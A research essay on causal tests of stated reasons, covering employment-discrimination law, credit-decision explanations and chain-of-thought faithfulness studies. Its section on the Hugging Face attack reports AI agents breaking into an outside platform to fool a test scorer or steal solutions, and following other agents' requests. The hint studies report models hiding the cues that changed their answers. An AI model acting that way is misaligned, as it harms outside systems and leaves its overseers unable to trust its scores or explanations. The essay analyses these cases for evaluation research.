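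Under the but-for test, Gorsuch writes, we "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." An event often has many but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, both mistakes may be but-for causes of the collision. An employer therefore cannot escape liability by pointing to another factor that contributed to its decision. If it fires women who support the Yankees but not men who do, it fires those women because of their sex, even though their support for the team is also a cause.

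He then applies the test to an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men. If the employer would have kept a woman who was attracted to men, the man's sex was a but-for cause. Gorsuch says this holds even though the employees might tell their friends that they lost their jobs for being gay, not for being men. He reasons that people in conversation mention the cause that seems most informative, which doesn't remove the other causes. Lewis said much the same about the Queen and the flowers.

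Krishnamurthi (2022), in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, objects that this comparison changes the employee's sexual orientation as well as his sex. The employee was a gay man, while the imagined woman is attracted to men and therefore heterosexual. We could instead imagine a woman attracted to women, who is also gay and whom the employer would also have fired. To choose between these comparisons, Krishnamurthi and Mitchell Berman propose that when one change forces another, we should not alter a fact that we know was among the employer's reasons if we could alter one that probably wasn't. The employer's reason was that the man was gay, so we should keep that fixed, and his sex then makes no difference.

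Interventions cannot settle this dispute. By definition, any two of sex, attraction and orientation determine the third, so we cannot change one while holding the other two fixed. Gorsuch has another argument that doesn't depend on the choice of comparison. He imagines an employer that fires anyone it knows to be homosexual, and an employee who brings a wife to the office party. The employer has to know the employee's sex before it can apply its policy. This makes it easier to believe that sex was a cause, because the employer used that information.

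But Krishnamurthi points out that the same reasoning fails to protect bisexual employees. An employer that fires a man for being bisexual would presumably also fire a bisexual woman, so changing only his sex would not have saved his job. It would be strange for the law to protect a gay man but not a bisexual man from the same prejudice.

### What remains of *McDonnell Douglas*

If a decision can have several but-for causes, a stated reason can be true but incomplete. Judge Tjoflat (2025) applied this point to pretext in *Ismael v. Roundtree*. Ahmed Ismael, a deputy sheriff in Georgia who was born in Iraq, complained that a senior officer kept calling him a terrorist. Eight days later the sheriff's office fired him, saying he had used his patrol car to look for a job in another county.

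Ismael had made the trips, but former colleagues said that officers often used patrol cars for personal errands and that nobody punished them. The trial court gave this evidence no weight because it didn't show that the stated reason was false, and dismissed the case. The appeals court reversed and sent the case back without deciding whether the sheriff's office had retaliated. Tjoflat reasoned that an employer's stated reason could be true and a cause of the firing while retaliation was another but-for cause. An employee who has to disprove the stated reason might then lose before trial for failing to prove something he wouldn't need to prove at trial.

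The argument also applies to Dana. If her manager would have kept a late man and would also have kept a punctual woman, he can truthfully say that he fired her for being late, but he has left out another cause, her sex.

*Ames* changed only the first step of the procedure. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that an Ohio agency had passed her over and demoted her in favour of gay colleagues. Lower courts had required extra evidence from her at the first step because she belonged to a majority group, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. The Court merely assumed that the rest of the framework applies when a judge decides whether a case should go to trial. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, added that the third step demands too much, since an employee can win under the motivating-factor rule even if the employer's stated reason was part of its real reason.

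Some appeals judges agree with Thomas but still apply the *McDonnell Douglas* framework. In the Fifth Circuit's *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (2026), an employee said that the company had fired him because of his race and his complaints about discrimination. The company cited repeated breaches of its purchasing rules and about $215 of personal spending on a company card. Two of the three judges said that the framework was wrong, but the court said that its own precedents still bound it to use it. The court ruled for the company because the employee had little evidence beyond his own impressions and the timing.

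The Supreme Court has so far left the McDonnell Douglas framework in place. It declined to reconsider the framework in January 2026 (Gurrieri, *High Court Turns Down Chance To Review McDonnell Douglas*, 2026) and again in May (Mealey's, *High Court Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI Bias, More*, 2026). It also declined in a later race discrimination case (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*).

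### Reasons for automated decisions

In discrimination cases, an employer usually explains itself because someone has sued, but lenders in the United States have to explain refusals routinely. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant who is refused credit has a right to the specific principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.

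The regulation doesn't make lenders use the but-for test to decide which reasons were the principal ones. The commentary accepts various methods. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, and another uses the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and the scores are as follows:

| | Income | Credit history | Time in job | Total |
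|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 10 | 25 | 15 | 50 |
| Average among those who only just passed | 18 | 24 | 18 | 60 |
| Average among all applicants | 20 | 36 | 19 | 75 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall depends on the comparison group. Compared with people who only just passed, it is in income, and there is no shortfall in credit history. Compared with all applicants, it is in credit history. The biggest shortfall also need not be a but-for cause of the refusal in any useful sense. Raising the income score to 18, the average among those who only just passed, would give a total of 58, and the lender would still refuse.

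The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 guidance that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex to explain. The regulation itself requires this, so the duty doesn't depend on the status of the guidance. But a lender that uses a complex model may not have a list of scores like the one above, in which case it must first find out which factors the model used.

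European law comes closer to a but-for test. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The EU's data protection regulation gave her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice held that this meant an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company says its explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs her right to the information against the company's interest in secrecy.

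The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Such counterfactual explanations are often helpful because they tell people what they might change. But if a refusal is overdetermined, no single change would have reversed it, so a company that reports only single changes would give the applicant no reason. The Court offered counterfactual explanations as one acceptable kind, however, so a company could also report what would happen if several facts changed together.

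Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The organisation that made the decision has to explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this article applies from 2 August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems.

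The article doesn't specify a test for a system's role, though this seems to be a causal question. Suppose a loan officer refuses a loan after seeing that an AI system rated the applicant as high-risk. If the officer would have refused anyway after reading the file, the rating fails the but-for test, though it may still have been a motivating factor. A bank applying the but-for test could then say that the system made no difference, even if the officer remembered relying on it.

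## Applying the tests to a model's stated reasons

Suppose a lending model refuses an applicant and gives "low income" as its reason. Anyone who repeats this as the cause of the refusal could be making three different claims:

- The cited factor made a difference. The income figure in the application helped cause the refusal.
- The written reasoning made a difference. The words "low income" in the model's chain of thought helped cause the refusal.
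- A matching internal state made a difference. Some part of the network represented the income as low, and this helped cause the refusal.

We would test these claims by changing the application, the text or the network's internal values. If the model explained its refusal only after refusing, the explanation cannot have caused the refusal, so only the claims about the income figure and the internal state need testing.

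An income figure and an internal state representing low income can each cause a refusal without the other. If the model infers from the postcode that the applicant is poor, and refuses for that reason, the internal state caused the refusal but the income figure did not. If the model responds to the number of digits in the figure, an income of £9,500 could cause a refusal without the model representing it as low.

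Deleting a reason from a model's chain of thought tests whether the decision depended on those words, but this is easily mistaken for a test of whether it depended on the fact they describe. Suppose we delete "low income" and the model still refuses. The refusal didn't depend on those words, but it may still have depended on the income, because the figure is still in the application.

### Three lending models

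Take an applicant who has a low income, recently defaulted on a debt, and lives in an area with a bad record of repayment. Three models refuse her, and all three write "low income":

- Version A checks her income and her debts separately and refuses if either check fails. Both fail.
- Version B checks her debts first, finds the default and refuses. It would have read her income only if there had been no default.
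- Version C uses only her postcode.

Let $L$, $D$ and $P$ be 1 for low income, a recent default and a bad postcode, and let $R$ be 1 if the model refuses. Version B needs another variable, $F$, which is 1 if the model reads the income and finds it too low. The equations are

$$\text{A: } R = L \vee D \qquad \text{B: } F = L \wedge \neg D,\; R = D \vee F \qquad \text{C: } R = P.$$

The table gives the results of the but-for test, the NESS test and the 2015 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition.

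| Version | Test | Low income | Recent default | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | But-for | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| A | NESS | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| A | Halpern–Pearl | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | Not a cause |
| B | But-for | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| B | NESS | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| B | Halpern–Pearl | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
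| C | But-for | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| C | NESS | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| C | Halpern–Pearl | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |

"Low income" is a true but incomplete reason in version A and a false one in the other two. It fails the but-for test in all three versions, so that test can't be used to distinguish a true reason from a false one here, but the other two tests can. In version B, the model never reads the income, so the income can't lead to a refusal. It therefore fails the NESS test for the same reason as the poisoned tea that Mary never drank. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, we hold $F$ at its actual value of 0 and remove the default. The model then approves the loan, so the default alone caused the refusal.

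That result depends on including $F$ in the model. Without $F$, version B has the same equation as version A, and low income is part of the cause in both.

### What edited applications can show

Someone who can't see inside the models can still edit the application and submit it again:

| Change to the application | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the income | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Remove the default | Refused | Refused | Refused |
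| Do both | Approved | Approved | Refused |
| Change only the postcode | Refused | Refused | Approved |

Raising the income alone, the obvious test of the stated reason, gives the same result for all three models. Changing two facts together distinguishes version C from the other two. No application, in the table or outside it, can distinguish A from B, because both models refuse exactly those people who have a low income or a recent default. Any test that uses only inputs and outputs must therefore give A and B the same score, however much data it uses. If the models' answers vary by chance, this is still true as long as A and B have the same probability of refusing each application.

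A model that checked income first and stopped before reaching the default would also give these results, and "low income" would then be the complete reason. So the same inputs and outputs are compatible with a stated reason that is complete, incomplete, or false.

This limits some well-known methods for explaining a model's outputs. Watson and colleagues calculate how necessary and sufficient a factor is from the model's outputs over some range of inputs, so low income must get the same scores in A and B. SHAP, a widely used method, divides the credit for an output among the input's features. It adds the features in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result. For an applicant who starts with a high income and no default, low income gets all the credit if it is added first, because it turns approval into refusal, and none if the default is added first. Each factor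 therefore scores one half. This seems fair for version A, but in version B it gives half the credit to income, which the model never read.

Urbaniak and colleagues make the same complaint using the example of the Old Boys' Club Bank, which rejects women without checking their credit and so works like version B. They report that SHAP tends to split responsibility roughly evenly between Alice's gender and her credit. Their method avoids this mistake if it has the right causal model of the bank, but they acknowledge that many mechanisms can fit the same data equally well.

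To separate A from B, we need to see what happened between the application and the refusal. This is easiest when the lender is a group of AI agents that send each other messages. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a signed record in which every message lists the earlier messages it acts on and its intended effect. Their system first discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome, then applies the Halpern–Pearl definition to the rest. Before it reports a cause, it reruns the agents without that cause to check that the outcome becomes less likely. They prove that this procedure agrees with the NESS test for the kinds of incident they consider.

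If separate agents reported on income and debts in version A, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In version B the income agent would not have sent a report, so its degree would be 0. However, an agent's list of the messages it acted on is itself a stated reason. The rerun can show that an agent cited a message with no effect, but Du and Chen acknowledge that their system can't detect influences outside the recorded messages.

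No such record exists inside a single language model. The whole application is part of its input, so "never read" can only mean that the income figure had no effect on the internal steps that led to the refusal. Showing this takes a method such as activation patching, which replaces part of the network's internal state with the state from another run. A chain of thought is easier to examine, but it may not describe those steps accurately. If the model wrote "there is a default, so I won't check the income", we would still have to find out whether it decided that way.

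### Four conditions for faithfulness

Barez and colleagues allow a faithful explanation to leave out the details of the model's computation, just as a good account of a car engine leaves out most of the molecules. Their requirements for faithfulness come to four conditions:

- Causal relevance: each step of the reasoning matters. If we can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
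- Causal dependence: the conclusion depends on the reasoning, and not on a hidden motive or on something the model had already settled.
- Completeness: the reasoning includes every critical cause.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the appropriate standards, such as logic or the law.

Their example of a failure of dependence is a model asked to find the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. The prompt includes a false hint that these lengths add up to 32. The model may work through the earlier steps correctly, then copy the hint and answer 32 instead of 30 without mentioning where the number came from.

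Soundness shouldn't be a condition for faithfulness, because an accurate report of bad reasoning is still faithful. In the 2025 version of the paper, Barez and colleagues made correct reasoning part of the definition of faithfulness. The 2026 version calls it "not a strict requirement" but contradicts this by still describing the four conditions, including soundness, as jointly necessary.

Causal relevance is more of a problem, because it applies a but-for test to each step. Suppose versions A and B write down the facts and then decide from those notes. The best explanation from version A would be "low income and a recent default, either of which is enough". The model still refuses if we change only "low income" to "high income" in the notes, or only the part about the default. Both steps therefore fail, although the explanation is perfect. The best explanation from version B, "a recent default",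 fails too, because without the default the model would go on to read the income and refuse. Only version C could pass, by admitting that it used the postcode.

Barez and colleagues run into this problem when they discuss models that can reach an answer in several ways. In their example, a model explains that the square root of 144 is 12 because 144 = 12 × 12. When researchers delete that step, the model still answers 12, and the paper concludes that the step had little causal effect. That may be right. But the model would also still answer 12 if the step had produced the original answer and the model relied on memory only after the step was deleted, or if the step and memory had both produced the answer at the same time. The paper mentions that one route can take over when another is blocked, which is a good reason not to draw the conclusion from the deletion alone.

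Causal dependence is easier to defend if we apply it to the reasoning as a whole. If we change both facts in version A's notes, the model approves the loan, so the refusal did depend on the notes. A model whose decision was already fixed would refuse whatever the notes contained. This reading also fits the paper's examples of ulterior motives and explanations invented afterwards.

We could then weaken causal relevance along the lines of the Halpern–Pearl definition, counting a step as relevant if it belongs to a smallest set of steps whose replacement changes the answer, with any inactive backup held inactive. Both of version A's steps would pass, as would version B's default, while padding would still fail. But, as with the Halpern–Pearl definition itself, a long chain would have too many combinations of steps to test them all.

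The strict condition would make a model with two good grounds for a decision look less faithful than a model with one bad ground. A developer who trained models to pass it could end up rewarding decisions that depend on a single fact. One might still prefer the strict condition because it errs on the side of distrust.

The explanation that version A gave, "low income", still fails completeness because the default operated too. Barez and colleagues call an explanation "lossy, not false" when it leaves out a hidden shortcut, and "actively misleading" when it describes a process that did not produce the answer. By that standard, "low income" is lossy in version A and misleading in version B. They also note that a hidden shortcut may leave no sign in the text, in which case only a test of the model's internals can find it.

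### Explanations that predict

We could avoid looking inside the model by instead judging an explanation by how well it lets people predict what the model would do with changed inputs. "We refuse anyone with a low income or a recent default" perfectly predicts the decisions of versions A and B. The applicant can't learn from it which fact led to her refusal, but she doesn't need to know that to decide whether to apply again. "Low income" alone is a poor guide to both versions, because it suggests that a pay rise would be enough.

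An explanation can meet either standard without meeting the other. In version B, "a recent default" is the whole cause of the refusal, but an applicant given that explanation might clear the debt, apply again and be refused for her income. Barez and colleagues write that we may rely on complete reasoning to predict a model's behaviour, but this is true only if the reasoning also mentions backup causes that had no effect in this case.

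Conversely, "low income" may predict version C well if most people in bad postcodes are poor. The predictions go wrong only when the tester tries a rich applicant from a bad postcode, so the result depends on which inputs the tester chooses. Like Lambert's presence at the seminar, income would be a reason to think that the model will refuse, but not the reason why it refuses.

Barez and colleagues discuss a related defence of unfaithful explanations. A medical model might reach the right diagnosis by copying a similar case from its training data, then justify it from a textbook. The textbook explanation doesn't describe how the model reached the diagnosis, but it helps a doctor check it. They reply that doctors may come to trust such explanations too much, and that systematic errors could go unnoticed until someone examines the actual computation. The defence and the reply both seem right,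 because the textbook explanation can support this diagnosis but doesn't help a doctor predict when copying will produce a wrong one.

Even if no application can distinguish version A from version B, it matters which one a bank is using when a rule concerns what the lender actually considered, as Regulation B does. "Low income" would be an accurate reason for version A and an inaccurate one for version B. The difference is more serious if we replace low income with the applicant's sex, because version A would then have counted her sex against her, while version B would never have used it.

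The difference also matters when someone changes the system instead of the application. Suppose the bank decides that a human must review every refusal in which the model used income data. The applicant would get a review under version A but not under version B. The predictive standard suits people who have to deal with a model as it is, but anyone who has to judge or repair the model needs to know the causes.

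### Motives in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised OpenAI's account as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The remedy depends on which account is right, since hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

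METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its conclusion largely on what the agents had written. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do much of the reading. It examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining, and tagged every motive that it found in their reasoning:

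| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol also tagged each agent with a primary motive, which was the scorer for around 60% of agents and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the tags carefully.

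The two most common tags were applied to 97 and 89 of the 100 agents, so at least 86 agents had both. Each of those agents could be like version A, with two motives that both operated, or like version B, with one that had no effect. An agent's reasoning can show that it mentioned both motives, but not which would have been enough without the other. Calling one motive "primary" is therefore partly a guess about what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

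METR had some evidence besides the tags. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for solutions. One agent that coordinated many others also hoped that Hugging Face's computers were running the programs the agents had to hack. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, as we would expect if that hope had motivated it. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may instead have used up its budget.

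The agents' actions may also have had causes that they didn't write down. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they followed requests from each other. METR did not investigate this. If this explanation is right, some agents may have joined because others had, and their remarks about the scorer may have made little difference. One agent gave two reasons: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

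METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the attackers ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

A proper test would restart the agents many times from just before they joined the attack, with a simulated Hugging Face as the target. Some runs would go ahead unchanged for comparison. In the others, researchers could:

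- give the agents the scorer's code, to see whether they lose interest in the attack;
- give them the solutions, or proof that their tasks have none;
- do both at once, in case either motive was enough;
- remove the messages from other agents;
- delete the stated motive from the chain of thought and let the agent continue, to see whether the words themselves mattered.

METR could not do this with the model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that even its own researchers could not use it. Barez and colleagues argue that we can hold a model's explanations to a higher standard than a person's, partly because we are free to inspect a model's internals. Here the investigators could not even ask the model another question. They could still run GPT-5.6 Sol, but its motives may have differed from the deactivated model's.

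## Changing the input to test the factor a model cites

METR could not rerun the model behind most of the Hugging Face attackers, but researchers can usually rerun a model with part of its input changed. This lets them apply a but-for test to anything in the input, whether or not the model cited it.

### Hints

A hint experiment tests whether a model's explanation omits a cause of its answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer changes to B, the hint passes the but-for test, so an explanation that cites only the merits of B leaves out a cause.

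*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. The researchers suggested wrong answers to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, or arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. The models' explanations fluently supported the new answers and almost never mentioned the suggestion or the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

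Hints still change the answers of some newer models. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. One set of six hints changed its answers 35% of the time on average, and another set of six changed them 16% of the time. But Mayne, Kang and colleagues wrote in an early 2026 summary of their paper *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the leading models now mostly ignore such hints. Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore them reliably, and Anthropic stopped using the measure with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

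It is good that the hints change few answers, but this leaves few explanations to check, so the result tells us little about explanations. A model that ignores a hint attributed to a Stanford professor may also still respond to something that nobody thought to plant.

The experiment also leaves out every question where the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model would have worked out on its own that the answer is B, but copies it from the hint instead. It answers B with or without the hint, so removing the hint changes nothing. Yet the hint caused the answer, and the model's own ability was a preempted backup, like the assassin who held his fire. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) treats such questions as cases where removing the hint would make no difference. That label is correct for a study of whether the answer would change,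 but it would be wrong for a study of what produced the answer.

Published disclosure rates therefore describe only the questions where the hint changed the answer. If the hints point to correct answers, the rates leave out more questions as models improve, because a better model would have found more of those answers without help. A smaller error in the other direction comes from answers that would have changed on a second attempt even without a hint, so we can only estimate a probability of necessity.

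### Inserted words

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova and colleagues (2023) inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input instead of a hint, and looked for cases where the answer changed. They counted the explanation of the new answer as unfaithful if it didn't mention the inserted word.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model is told that four horses are pulling a carriage and must decide whether this fits the claim that the horses are scrawny. The model first treats the two sentences as compatible, but after the researchers describe the horses as "joyous", it decides that the sentences contradict each other and explains that joyous horses are not scrawny. The explanation passes the test because it mentions the word that changed the model's answer, even though the reasoning is poor.

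The test has two weaknesses. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because the explanation would always include the inserted word. The test also measures only whether the top answer changes, so a word that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts, but one that moves it from 1% to 49% doesn't.

Their alternative measures how far each word shifts the model's probabilities. If $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after the insertion, the shift is

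$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

They then calculate the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A model that mentions every inserted word scores zero, because its mentions don't indicate which words mattered. The two measures can give very different results, as in these results for Llama 2 70B, which gave its explanations after its answers.

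| Task | Words that changed the answer but went unmentioned | Correlation between shift and mention |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how two sentences are related | 29.3% | 0.41 |
| Answer a common-sense question with five options | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| Pick the sentence that defies common sense | 70.0% | 0.17 |

The five-option questions look best on the first measure and worst on the second. The model's explanations for these repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words had any effect.

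*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 62 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models scored better. Training models to follow instructions made no consistent difference, and much of the apparent difference came from the length of the explanations, since longer ones mention more of the words that mattered and more of those that didn't. However, Hase and Potts did not find that larger models were more faithful before special training, so the advantage of size may depend on the kind of test.

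An explanation can pass a word test without being faithful. The scoring program only checks whether the explanation contains the word, so one that used "joyous" in an irrelevant remark would pass. The test also can't detect a cause that was already in the input, because researchers only check for the word they added.

### Whole concepts

People usually explain decisions by citing things like age or income, not individual words. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) begins with a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman who both want a nursing job. GPT-3.5 chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, citing the candidates' skills, traits and ages. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never cited gender in either version.

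To turn this into a general method, Matton and colleagues define two quantities for each concept $C$ in a question $x$. The *causal effect* of the concept is how far the model's answers move when its value changes from $c$ to some other value $c'$, averaged over the alternatives:

$$CE(x, C) = \underset{c' \neq c}{\text{average}}\; D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $Y$ is the model's answer, and $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of the model's explanations, over the original and edited questions, that imply the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two quantities across all the concepts in the question. It is high if the model mostly cites the concepts that change its answers.

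In the experiments, GPT-4o listed the concepts and wrote the edited questions, and the researchers collected 50 responses to each. They used 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 medical exam questions from MedQA. The ranges in the table are 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
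| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals are too wide to tell us much about which model is the most faithful, but the individual questions are more revealing. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model has to decide who is incompetent. All three models almost always answered that it was undetermined, and the two GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. His actions were just as ambiguous, so the ambiguity can't be the whole reason for the original answers. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models cautious when a question mentions social groups, and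 that the models' explanations leave this out.

The method can mislead when concepts are correlated. If researchers delete a person's race but leave the name, the model may infer the race from the name, so the deletion changes nothing and race seems not to matter. Replacing the value works better than deleting it, because the model can use the new value. But the medical experiments used only deletions, since it is hard to know what effect a small change in a clinical measurement should have.

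For a medical question about a confused man found in a cold apartment, GPT-4o's explanations cited six of the nine concepts at least 92% of the time, but no concept had an effect above 0.06. The explanations may have been mostly invented, or the concepts may have overlapped so much that removing any one of them would not have changed the answer. The man's confusion, for example, appears both as his mental status and as his reason for coming to hospital. The lending model that refuses anyone with a low income or a recent default would produce the same pattern, even if it correctly cited both. Matton and colleagues propose changing several concepts together in future work, which would help with overdetermination if researchers chose the right combinations.

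### The missing control

Every edit in these experiments changes the wording as well as a fact, and language models are sensitive to wording. When an edit changes the answer, the new wording may therefore be responsible, but the experiments all rely on the assumption that the edited fact was.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked this with 919 patient descriptions from MedQA. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone. The difference, about seven patients, was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone does not show that gender affected the answers.

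For a fair comparison, the paraphrase should change about as much of the text as the edit does. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing medical descriptions from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14%. So for each edit, they calculate the fraction of tokens changed and have another model write a paraphrase that changes about the same fraction. They count the edit as having an effect of its own only if it changes the answers significantly more than the paraphrase does.

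They applied this to a 2025 study called MedPerturb, which had reported that Llama models' treatment decisions were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. The new analysis covered:

- four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations;
- three decisions about each of 100 patients, such as whether they should visit a clinic;
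- two models and five ways of measuring a change.

Only 5 of the 120 tests remained significant, and none of those involved gender. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model.

Repeating the original prompt many times is not a good enough control, because it measures how much the answers vary by chance but not how much they vary with wording. Yang and colleagues tried this control on the 24 combinations of edit, decision and model. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than chance variation, but 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with the effects of paraphrasing.

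A test this strict might miss real effects, so they tried it where they expected to find one. They asked the models whether the patient was male, then swapped the patient's gender. The smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more than with a paraphrase. They also tested Qwen3-32B on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography to describe a woman lowered the log-odds of the model answering "professor" by about half a unit. This rarely changed the answer, because the scores typically varied by 15 to 20 units. The gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, but the shift in log-odds was consistent enough to detect clearly.

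The biographies show why the direction of a change matters. A paraphrase changes the answers in no particular direction, whereas a bias pushes them one way. The nursing example is therefore more convincing than a count of changed answers would be, because GPT-3.5 moved towards the woman each time. Tests that use hints are also partly protected from confusing the two when there are several options, since random changes would not keep leading to the hinted one. Matton and colleagues' concept effects measure only how far the answers move, so they may partly reflect sensitivity to wording.

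The negative results are less conclusive than the positive ones. A hundred patients is a small sample, and correcting for many tests makes each test harder to pass. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of a medical description, which would make the comparison too demanding. Yang and colleagues accept this, and say their results fail to distinguish the effect of gender from the effect of wording but do not prove that gender has no effect.

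The comparison is also between averages, so gender could have decided the answer for some patients and a change of wording for others, even if the totals are equal. If one patient's diagnosis changes when we swap the gender, the edit made a difference to that diagnosis, but we don't know whether the model responded to the patient's gender or would have responded to almost any change in the sentence. We could find out more by making the same change in several ways, such as writing "female", changing only the pronouns, or using a woman's name, and seeing whether the result stays the same.

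### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Hints and swapped genders can only test causes that a researcher already has in mind. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) built an automated system called CHIVE that starts from surprising behaviour and looks for its cause. It has four stages:

1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
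2. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers to each version, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including `max`, then adds `min`. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returned 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two inputs `a` and `b` without changing the calculation, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as `upper` and `lower`, also led to the error, while `multiplier`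 and `offset` did not.

This is much better evidence than a single edit would give. The drop is far larger than the changes Yang and colleagues got from paraphrases, and the agent tested the same idea with different words. The edits that tested its failed hypotheses left the behaviour in place, so they also serve as a rough control. The main limitation is that the researchers kept only behaviour with a fairly concrete cause that one edit could isolate, so their data probably leave out overdetermined behaviour.

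They used the results to test three tools that translate a network's internal activity into something people can read. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour, with or without help from a tool. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two target models, and they did not help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

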